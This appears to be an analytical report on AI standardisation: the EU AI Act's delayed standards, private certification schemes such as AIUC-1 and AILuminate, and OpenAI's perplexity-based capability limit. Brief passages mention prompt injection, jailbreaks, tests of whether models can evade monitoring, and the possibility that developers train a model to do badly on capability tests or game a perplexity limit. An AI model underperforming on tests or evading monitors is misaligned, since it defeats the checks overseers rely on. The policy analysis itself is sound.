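The reply is fairly convincing about the drafting group, since somebody has to write the draft and a committee of 200 can't. Still, a right to make final comments is weaker than the right to withhold agreement that consensus gives a working group.

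It is less convincing about the formal vote. Skipping that vote also removes the chance to revise the text, because CEN then publishes the enquiry draft with only editorial corrections. If a consumer group pointed out during the enquiry that a provider could satisfy the human-oversight draft with training certificates alone, and the committee agreed, the committee would have to choose between the slower route with a formal vote and publishing a text it knew was weak. CEN and CENELEC promised to address such comments in the next version and to start preparing it immediately after publication. Meanwhile, companies could follow the weaker text and, if the Commission had cited it, claim the presumption of conformity.

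The Commission provides some protection against this. If its consultant assesses a draft negatively, the committee cannot skip the formal vote until it has resolved the problem. But this protects more against conflicts with the Act than against poor choices that the Act permits, and the Act leaves many choices open.

The shortcut may also remain in use after the emergency. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* sets out a plan to allow direct publication more generally from early 2027, provided that the committee has considered all the comments and agreed on no technical changes. That condition would address much of the objection, because a committee that accepted a serious criticism could not publish the draft unchanged.

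So far the measures have not sped up the work as much as the boards wanted. In December 2025 the committee expected a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to reach the enquiry on 23 January 2026, but it later split the draft. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) covers only logging and dates from mid-year, and the German public could not comment on the human-oversight part until August.

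### The first citation

EN 18286, the one standard that has reached the Official Journal, seems to have taken the ordinary route. The working group on quality management agreed unanimously on its draft on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. The enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. CEN's catalogue records a formal vote that closed on 11 June, so the committee apparently did not use the shortcut. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also dates the approval to June, while Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation around the world, dates the formal adoption to 12 July.

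EN 18286 was published that summer. On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything" and called it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The term "harmonised" was correct, since EU law applies it to any European standard adopted at the Commission's request. But following the standard did not give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act at that time.

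On 14 October 2026, the Official Journal published the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which includes the reference to EN 18286. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. As of 21 October, EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard cited in the Journal, and the others were still in development.

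EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality-management system. A company that follows it still has to find its own way to comply on data, human oversight and cybersecurity. There is also some doubt about whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. The 2025 request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, even though it asks for a harmonised standard on Article 17 as well. The European Parliament's researchers describe it more broadly, as covering "requirements and obligations". The difference has little practical effect for now, because these duties do not yet apply.

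### The postponed duties

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, with the standards late, the Commission proposed to link the start to the availability of standards and other support. This would have given any committee member who wanted the duties delayed a reason to work slowly. Legislators set fixed dates instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives providers of systems such as hiring tools another 16 months, until 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date.

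Its preamble gives several reasons for the postponement, of which JTC 21's late standards are probably the best known. National governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act, and companies lacked official guidance and common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself.

According to the preamble, the changes as a whole do not reduce the level of protection. That is hard to accept in the case of people who apply for jobs before the new duties apply, and some of the effect will last beyond 2027. A provider that puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 may keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. The later start date therefore allows more systems to qualify for this exemption. AI companies update their products often, which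 should limit the effect, but the exemption also gives them a reason to argue that an update was not significant.

The regulation also reduces the reach of the one finished standard, because all small and medium-sized companies can now meet the quality-management duty in a simplified way, an option previously limited to very small companies. But it gives standard-writers more work, because the Commission is to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those for particular products.

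The human-oversight standard could be ready before the new dates if it moves as fast as EN 18286, which took a little under six months from the end of its enquiry to adoption and about three more to citation. The German consultation on the human-oversight draft closed on 7 October 2026. At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would adopt the standard in late March 2027 and the Commission would cite it around the end of June, five months before the duties begin. That would be tight for a company that had waited for the standard before designing its product. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, before the projected adoption, so the Commission would probably have to extend it. CEN and CENELEC could save the necessary weeks by skipping the formal vote, but they will be most tempted to do so when a draft is difficult and most needs revision.

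### "Strictly necessary" in the data standard

Even a finished standard can fail to resolve a hard question that legislators left open. The Commission's request requires the data standards to "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 10, but the committee decided to leave out paragraph 5, which covers the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias.

A provider that wants to check whether its hiring tool turns away disabled applicants has to know which applicants are disabled, and health data is among the personal data that European law protects most strictly. Article 10(5) allowed the provider to use such data only to the extent "strictly necessary", and only if using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The provider also had to restrict access to the data, delete it afterwards and record why it was needed.

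A standard could turn this into a procedure. It might require the provider to test the tool on synthetic applicants first, calculate how uncertain the result was, and use real health records only if the uncertainty exceeded a stated limit. JTC 21 wrote no such procedure. Davenport (2025), the working group's convenor, gave the reasons in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The Act's paragraph is a conditional permission, not a requirement. The committee also had no prior practice to draw on and lacked specific knowledge, particularly of how to standardise "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled". Davenport added that help would be welcome.

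Providers don't have to use the permission, but Article 10 also obliges them to examine their data for bias, and they often can't do that properly without knowing who belongs to which group. A cautious provider might test only for age and sex, which are not in the specially protected categories, and never discover that its tool rejects disabled people. Another might collect far more health data than it needs and call all of it necessary. An auditor would have no basis in the standard for objecting to either.

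The lack of prior practice is a better reason for not setting a limit. Standard-writers usually record what an industry has already learned to do, and here there was little to record. Inventing a limit would have required the committee to make another value judgement, this time about how much privacy to give up for better evidence of discrimination.

The companion standard on bias had a similar difficulty. In June 2025 Davenport was also asking for help with its clause on measuring bias. By December its planned scope included bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so a company's own description of its tool would help determine which biases count.

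Legislators revised the rule on sensitive data in 2026 but did not define "strictly necessary". Regulation 2026/1744 places the rule in a new Article 4a and extends the permission to use such data to employers that use high-risk tools, and to providers and users of other AI systems. Many more organisations may now have to interpret the phrase for themselves. JTC 21 now has less reason to help them, because the Commission's request covers Article 10 but not Article 4a.

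## Standards written by companies, consortia and start-ups

Companies that sell AI have customers who want some assurance before JTC 21 finishes its standards. Much of that assurance comes from private schemes, which are standards, benchmarks and certificates that a company, consortium or non-profit issues outside the recognised standards bodies. Anyone can start a scheme, and the founder decides who writes the text, who pays for it and whether anyone checks compliance.

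### Why private schemes appear

The most obvious attraction of these standards is speed. An ISO project has 36 months to reach its final vote. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched publicly in July 2025 with a standard for AI agents, about seven months before the US government's testing centre began its own initiative on the subject.

Private organisations also fill gaps in official standards. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, existing certifications covered neither an agent's unauthorised actions nor prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. No European standard covers general-purpose models, so their developers have been writing guidance for themselves.

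Buyers add to the pressure for standards, because a bank considering an AI agent needs to know what to ask the vendor. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author has joined AIUC's consortium, argues that organisations without a standard improvise, usually badly. Insurers have a similar need for standards.

The last motive is political, because a government that is satisfied with the companies' own standards has less reason to legislate. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the labs agreed under it to establish standards and best practices. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms more critically, as an instruction to press ahead, project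 optimism and "police yourselves".

The companies' motives seem to go beyond avoiding regulation. In a September essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them, according to The Rundown AI. But a company that expects binding rules also has a reason to write the voluntary version first, since legislators may well start from the existing text.

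### Four schemes compared

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI developers. The company AIUC links AIUC-1, its standard for agents, to audits and insurance. AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium better known for measuring the speed of AI chips. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit with corporate members, publishes a list of AI controls and a register of companies that have answered questions about those controls.

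| | Frontier Model Forum | AIUC-1 | AILuminate | CSA controls and register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Forum staff and member developers | AIUC, with a consortium of companies | An MLCommons working group | CSA staff and volunteer experts |
| Who pays | Member developers | AIUC's investors and the companies seeking certificates | MLCommons members | CSA members and fees |
| Who audits | Nobody | Outside auditors and testers | MLCommons runs the test | Nobody at the first level; an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier at the second |
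| How often it changes | When the Forum sees a need | Quarterly | No fixed schedule | No fixed schedule |
| What failure costs | Nothing formal | The certificate, and possibly insurance | A low grade | A missing or weaker entry |
| Use in late 2026 | Member developers | UiPath and ElevenLabs among others; total unclear | Major developers' models at the 2024 launch; current use unclear | Unclear |

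Only AIUC-1 attaches a direct financial consequence to failure, through insurance. The other three depend mostly on reputation, and a company can ignore a scheme that none of its customers ask about.

### Guidance from the leading developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) credits it with a key role in pioneering "frontier AI frameworks", in which a developer states which severe dangers it will test its models for, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. The report also calls the Forum's technical papers the most comprehensive resource on putting these frameworks into practice. The Forum is praising its own work, but the claim is plausible because few people outside the member companies know how the work is done.

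None of this guidance comes with an audit or a certificate. A member that disregards a technical paper may embarrass itself in front of its peers, but it doesn't lose a credential it could show customers.

The Frontier Model Forum's newest text is a draft framework on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anyone may email comments until 21 December 2026, and the Forum plans to update the framework as people discover new techniques, which is far quicker than ISO's five-year review. But the Forum will consider the comments "in consultation with our members" and adopt the relevant ones, so the companies whose models people jailbreak will help decide which comments are relevant. Outside researchers who think the draft is too lenient have no vote, whereas an IEEE working group has to answer the comments of everyone who votes "no".

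The Forum also funds research. It has allocated more than $10 million through the AI Safety Fund, so its members have some influence over which safety tests scientists develop, as well as over the guidance on using them.

### A standard tied to insurance

AIUC launched with $15 million in seed funding and a plan to provide a standard, audits and liability cover together. Fortune (2025) describes the precedents for this idea. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first mutual fire insurer after devastating house fires, insurers helped create the laboratory UL to test electrical appliances, and car insurers later built crash-test standards. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told the magazine that independent bodies, not Toyota, do the crash testing, which is only partly right because Toyota also crashes many of its own cars. American law lets carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety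 standards, and the insurers' tests added public ratings that buyers could compare.

Insurance Journal (2025) reported at launch that AIUC-1 builds on NIST's framework, the EU's AI Act and MITRE's ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and turns them into requirements an auditor can check. AIUC would test a vendor's AI agent against those requirements, then offer to insure the vendor and its customers against the agent's failure. The standard has more than 50 safeguards in six areas. Certificates last a year, with outside tests every quarter, so a vendor that replaces its model after passing cannot go the full year without another test.

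Resilient Cyber credits the standard to an "AI Use Case Consortium" whose members include Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle, while Fortune and Insurance Journal describe it as the start-up's own. Some of the consortium's members sell agents, and a company that earns money from certificates and insurance controls the scheme. A buyer who sees the standard credited to a consortium of banks and software companies may think the scheme more neutral than it is.

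UiPath and ElevenLabs both passed testing to become certified. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, had outside testers run its products through more than 2,000 risk scenarios, according to Aguardic, a compliance-software vendor. Aguardic also names the established audit firm Schellman, which suggests that AIUC no longer does all the checking itself. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was tested with more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AINews. Certification made its agents eligible for what the outlet calls the first insurance policy for AI voice agents.

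Aguardic says that ISO/IEC 42001 confirms a company has the right management system, whereas AIUC-1 confirms that its agents "actually do what they're supposed to do". The first claim is fair, but the second is overstated. If an agent handles all 2,000 scenarios correctly, and they are a random sample of its real work, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.15%. That still allows up to about 1,500 failures in a million tasks. The rate under attack could be much higher, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Even so, passing the tests is better evidence about the product than a certificate for the company's management system.

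Insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict that an ordinary certifier lacks: if it passes a careless vendor, it may have to pay that vendor's claims. This incentive is strongest when the insurer bears the loss itself. Many insurance start-ups instead sell policies on behalf of larger insurers and earn a commission, so they gain more from adding customers than from testing them strictly. The larger insurer would then have to insist on strict tests, but it may have too little claims history to know which tests matter.

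Insurers also care only about harm that somebody can claim for. If a voice agent promises a customer a refund that the company never authorised, the loss is easy to see and price. A job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects will probably never find out, so she won't sue and no insurer will pay. A standard designed around insurance could therefore be strict about refunds and lax about discrimination, even if nobody intended that.

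The Cloud Security Alliance has its own AI register, but its website also carries a guide to AIUC-1. The guide recommends certification especially to companies in regulated fields such as healthcare, finance and defence. *What to Make of AIUC-1* is more cautious. It treats a new certification as a claim that has to earn credibility through repeated scrutiny, and says the certificate's value will depend on the scheme's structure, its governance and whether the market accepts it.

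### A benchmark and a register

AILuminate tests how a chatbot answers prompts about hazards. MLCommons released the first full version in December 2024. A working group of company engineers, academics and other researchers wrote 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. MLCommons published half of them for practice and kept the other half secret so that developers could not train their models on the official test. Other AI models judge whether each of the chatbot's answers breaks the rules.

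The grades run from "Poor" to "Excellent", and most depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference system built from small, openly available models. If the reference system gives unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts, a chatbot earns "Poor" for a rate above 6%, "Fair" for 3% to 6%, "Good" for 1% to 3%, and "Very Good" for less than 1%. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, of fewer than one unsafe answer in a thousand.

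"Good" therefore means roughly "as safe as the reference models", which may not be safe enough for a particular use. A bank could reasonably accept it for a chatbot that explains opening hours, but a mental-health service should want more. MLCommons leaves that decision to the buyer. At the launch, Anthropic's Claude models received "Very Good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o received "Good". The one "Poor" went to OLMo, a research model from a non-profit institute that had not designed it as a safe consumer product. A developer with a safety team could pass comfortably, so the first version put little pressure on the companies with the most users. It also tested only single prompts, whereas an agent can do damage over a long series of steps that each look harmless.

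The CSA's approach is closer to an ISO management-system standard. Its AI Controls Matrix, published in July 2025, lists 243 control objectives in 18 areas, from data security to the supply chain, and maps them to ISO/IEC 42001 and other frameworks. At the first level of the register, a company fills in a questionnaire about these controls, and the CSA publishes the answers without requiring a site visit. The second level requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire that has passed the CSA's automated scoring, which uses AI.

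A company can describe itself too favorably in a self-assessment questionnaire, but the answers are public. A customer can therefore compare vendors without sending each one a list of questions, and a false answer could later serve as evidence in a lawsuit. The second level adds outside review, mainly by relying on ISO's certificate. A company that already holds the certificate gains a listing, though the auditor may have learned nothing new about its products.

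### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

These schemes check how companies manage, secure or test their AI, but they don't limit how capable it may become. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a standard that would limit capability as measured by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, calculate −log *p*, and average the result over a large sample. This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity:

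loss = −(1/N) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

When the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction.

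Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures on 22 November and argued for perplexity as a measure that labs could compare and use in shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.70, and expected today's methods of auditing models to get worse. Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning.

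Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but that labs should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind. OpenAI said it had already paused training in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty.

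### Objections to the limit

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He supports shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but objects to using it alone as a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable. He argues that such a limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning and leave them free to spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

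Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems and behaving well. Loss measures only pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

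| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

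Kaplan's examples are strong but fairly old. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures to mean that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, with a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A limit on pretraining that would have had little effect in 2024 could therefore have a large effect now.

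Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast models improve when perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is held constant. It covers 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose pretrained versions had equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the result carries over to the leading labs, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because labs under a cap would also move money and researchers into reinforcement learning. Kaplan and Lorica worry about this shift because reinforcement learning has its own safety problems.

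Developers could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite. It would comply with any limit, yet might still be highly capable at everything else. An auditor would catch that at once, but a developer might also change its training objective or data for a legitimate reason and make perplexity look worse as a side effect. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch the worst cases by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining a model to bring out hidden abilities.

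### Whom each measure would bind

Even an honest measurement can favour one company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the document into 1,250 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Under a limit of 0.7, the first could continue and the second would have to stop. OpenAI staff answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. It is easy, since dividing by words or characters instead of tokens gives both models the same result. But somebody had to notice the problem first, and a lab that didn't help write the rule might have noticed too late.

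Other choices would shift the burden further. A limit on loss would mainly constrain labs that gain most from better pretraining and spare those that are good at reinforcement learning. A limit on computing power would constrain whoever uses the most chips. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses that number as its threshold, and a norm that started there would not cover these models.

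Anthropic has announced a different restraint for itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). If every lab did this, the wait would most slow the labs whose AI does much of their research and barely affect those that rely on human researchers.

Kaplan proposes replacing a single limit with a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the labs. His proposal would have caught o3 as well as GPT-4.5, and it would be harder to escape by changing the training method. But benchmarks go out of date quickly, while loss has held up well as a measure of progress, as Lorica notes. A developer could also train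 a model to do badly on the capability tests.

Each company's position partly serves its own interests. The simplest version of OpenAI's limit would have made Anthropic look closer to the limit, and Anthropic is the company objecting. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, so a low enough limit would stop OpenAI too. Kaplan's main evidence also comes from OpenAI's models, and it would be as much of a problem for the proposal if an academic had presented it.

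Larsen and colleagues favour the limit despite its flaws, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They expect that labs could amend a crude first standard as people found the loopholes. They worry more that labs could keep discovering better training methods without using them. If a company then broke the agreement, or a rival stole the methods, either could catch up very quickly. So they would also limit research on the methods themselves, which is much harder for an outsider to measure than perplexity.

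## Fragmentation and how to tell conflict from mere difference

A company that sells AI agents in Europe and America could easily be working with ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286, NIST's framework and AIUC-1 at the same time. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and describes organisations that can't decide which to adopt. But whether a large number of standards is a problem depends on how they relate to each other. Schiff also cites a 2010 study that found more than 250 technical standards behind a single laptop, where they work together.

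### Four relations between standards

Two standards can relate in four ways:

- Duplication: the requirements are the same, so a company that meets one standard has already met the other.
- Complement: the standards cover different matters, as standards for a car's brakes and its headlamps do.
- Difference: the standards cover the same matter with different requirements, and a company can meet both at extra cost.
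- Conflict: meeting one standard breaks the other.

Differing standards amount to fragmentation only when they conflict, meaning that a company cannot comply with both. Suppose one standard requires a company to keep an AI system's logs for at least six months, and another requires at least twelve. The company can meet both by keeping the logs for twelve months and paying for the extra storage. If the second standard instead required deletion after 30 days, no retention period would satisfy both.

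Some of the apparent crowding comes from the same standard appearing under more than one number. IEEE 7000 also has an ISO number, for example. The national standards bodies in CEN must adopt each European standard unchanged as a national one, so BSI sells EN 18286 as BS EN 18286. A database that listed every national version would have 34 entries for the same requirements.

Many other standards complement one another. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) mentions BS 30440, for validating AI in healthcare, and ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles. A firm that makes both medical scanners and cars would use the first for its scanners and the second for its cars.

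The general standards on risk, transparency and management often differ because several bodies have written about the same subjects in their own terms. They seem to conflict rarely, although nobody appears to have counted cases. ICC, the business lobby, has every reason to look for conflicts, but its list of overlaps and divergences includes no two standards that a company cannot meet at the same time. ICC also concedes that it is unclear whether differences in terminology lead to significant differences in practice.

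The nearest thing to a conflict in the research by Kilian and colleagues is the case of a legal-technology start-up that struggled to reconcile the duty to log what an AI system does with professional secrecy laws, which vary between EU countries. This is a clash between laws, so a single AI standard would not remove it. It may not be a true conflict if the company can record when the system ran and which version it used without storing what a client told a lawyer.

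Conflict is probably rare because most AI standards require processes, and a company can nearly always add another process, such as a second risk assessment or report. Standards that require particular results are harder to satisfy together. In the earlier hiring example, one standard required a tool to select exactly the qualified applicants and another required equal selection rates, and no tool could do both. Replacing general advice with numerical limits is therefore likely to create more true conflicts, even if the limits are an improvement.

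### One credit-scoring tool, three ideas of risk

The European Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 can look like a conflict between international and European standards. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Commission's AI Office had indicated by May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the AI Act. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that the two had "foundational differences" in how they understood risk and in the overall objective of their management systems. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17, on quality management.

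A credit-scoring tool that a software company develops and sells to a bank shows what those differences mean. McKinsey's *The European Union AI Act* notes that access to credit is among the Act's high-risk uses. The developer in this example is a software company because a bank that builds its own tool can meet most of Article 17 through existing banking rules.

Each year, 1,000 people who have taken a long career break, most of them mothers, apply to the bank for a loan. If the bank lent to them all, 900 would repay, earning it €500 each, and 100 would default, costing it €6,000 each. The bank would gain €450,000 and lose €600,000, for a net loss of €150,000. The tool cannot identify who will default, so it rejects all 1,000. A loan officer could identify them by reading each file, but at €500 a file this would cost €500,000, more than the good loans earn. The tool therefore saves the bank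 €150,000 a year and denies loans to 900 people who would have repaid them.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", whether good or bad. The software company must assess consequences for individuals and society as well as for itself, so the 900 applicants should appear in its records. The Commission's wording could easily obscure this requirement. But the company sets its own objectives and criteria for acceptable risk. If it sees the refusals mainly as a source of complaints and bad press, and expects few of either, it can accept them. A competitor that had made equal treatment one of its objectives would have to act, yet both companies could hold the certificate.

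CEN's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Harm means damage to health, property or the environment, or interference with people's fundamental rights, so the bank's saving of €150,000 does not reduce the risk. The company has to assess how likely the tool is to discriminate against the applicants and how serious that would be, considering how many people it affects, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the people are children or otherwise especially vulnerable. An annex describes how to consult those affected.

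The purpose also differs. The draft defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements, and notes that the concept in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, includes customers' expectations. The software company's customer is the bank, which is very happy with the tool, and that counts towards quality under ISO 9001 but not under the draft.

A separate draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), describes the method in more detail. The provider identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The European approach therefore mainly changes whose risk the company assesses. The software company still makes the first judgement about how much risk is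 acceptable in the case of the 900 refusals, though a regulator may disagree.

In NIST's framework, risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which can again be good or bad. The framework covers harm to people, organisations and wider systems such as the economy or the environment. In the earlier loan-scoring example, a company following it would compare refusal rates between groups, then decide for itself how much risk to tolerate by weighing the bank's possible losses against applicants' access to loans. It could also skip the comparison, because the framework is voluntary.

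| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 and the draft risk standard | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What risk means | The effect of uncertainty, good or bad | The probability and severity of harm | The probability and size of consequences, good or bad |
| Whose harm counts | The company's, individuals' and society's | That of people affected, plus property and the environment | That of people, organisations and wider systems |
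| Main purpose | Managing AI responsibly in line with the company's objectives | Complying with the AI Act | Helping organisations manage AI risk |
| Who sets the acceptable level | The company | The company, within the law | The company |
| The bank's €150,000 | May count in the tool's favour | Does not offset the harm | May count in the tool's favour |
| The 900 applicants | The company must assess the effect on them | The company must assess the risk to them and reduce it | The company should assess the effect on them |

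The software company can meet all three. It can analyse the harm to applicants as the European drafts require, record the results in its ISO/IEC 42001 system and organise the work under NIST's headings. ISO/IEC 42001 does not oblige anyone to refuse the 900 applicants. The Commission found that following the international standard is not enough to comply with Article 17, which is different from finding that it prevents compliance.

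Other evidence also suggests that the standards differ rather than conflict. A BSI presentation (2026) lists the requirements of Article 17 and shows that neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 supplies one of them, a strategy for regulatory compliance that includes conformity assessment. A company can add such a strategy to its existing system. Draft EN 18286 does not require a separate quality-management system, and CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* concludes that most organisations can "adapt rather than rebuild".

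The difference means some extra work for the company, but it could determine whether an applicant gets a loan. If the bank asks its supplier only for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it may get a well-documented tool that rejects her application.

### Crosswalks between frameworks

Companies that have to work with several frameworks often use a crosswalk, a table that matches the clauses of one framework with those of another. The draft of EN 18286 contains two, one for ISO 9001 and one for ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has staff training records for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can use the second crosswalk to help find where those records also count towards the European standard. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* recommends this use of the mapping, and Schiff recommends crosswalks more generally as a remedy for fragmentation.

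Crosswalks save work when the matched clauses call for the same evidence, but clauses with similar headings can have different purposes. Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers actions to address risks and opportunities, including the assessment of how AI systems could affect people. Clause 6.1 of the CEN draft has almost the same heading but covers only risks to the functioning of the quality-management system, such as the resignation of the only employee who understands it. The draft covers risks to applicants in clause 8.1. Someone who matched the two clauses numbered 6.1 would think the company had dealt with risk, but the comparison would leave out the risks to the 900 applicants.

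A crosswalk can correctly show that two frameworks both call for a risk assessment, but it usually doesn't record whose risk the company must assess, what evidence is sufficient, or whether the clause is a requirement or a suggestion. A manager who sees every row filled in may conclude that the company's compliance work is finished.

A good crosswalk therefore leaves some cells blank and explains partial matches. The dashes in BSI's presentation are more useful to a company than loose matches would be, even though BSI sells services for both standards and benefits when customers discover a gap. A crosswalk also has no legal force of its own. A company that matches its ISO/IEC 42001 documents to every clause of EN 18286 gains no presumption of conformity until it meets the European standard.

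### What companies expect to pay

The most detailed evidence on cost comes from Kilian and colleagues' interviews with 23 European organisations. These had between 5 and about 4,000 employees and included the AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of the founder's or management's time. One medical-technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000, and legal-technology companies gave figures of €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

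These are large sums for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees. The OECD summary *Making digital regulation work* gives a higher starting figure for small and medium-sized companies, about €200,000 a year, which may include management time as well as staff.

Most of the companies also said that implementing a single standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, typically takes 12 months, even with outside help. JTC 21 had about 35 standards and related documents planned at the time, so the researchers recommended reducing the number. The price of the documents is a minor issue by comparison, since all 35 would cost at most €10,500 at the researchers' assumed price of €100 to €300 each.

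The interviews show well what worried companies in early 2025, but the figures are mostly forecasts, and legislators have since postponed the high-risk duties and simplified quality management for smaller companies. The researchers also have their own interests. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Ebel also works at CertifAI, and Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture-capital firm. Some of these interests conflict, since AI developers want cheaper compliance and testing companies earn money from it.

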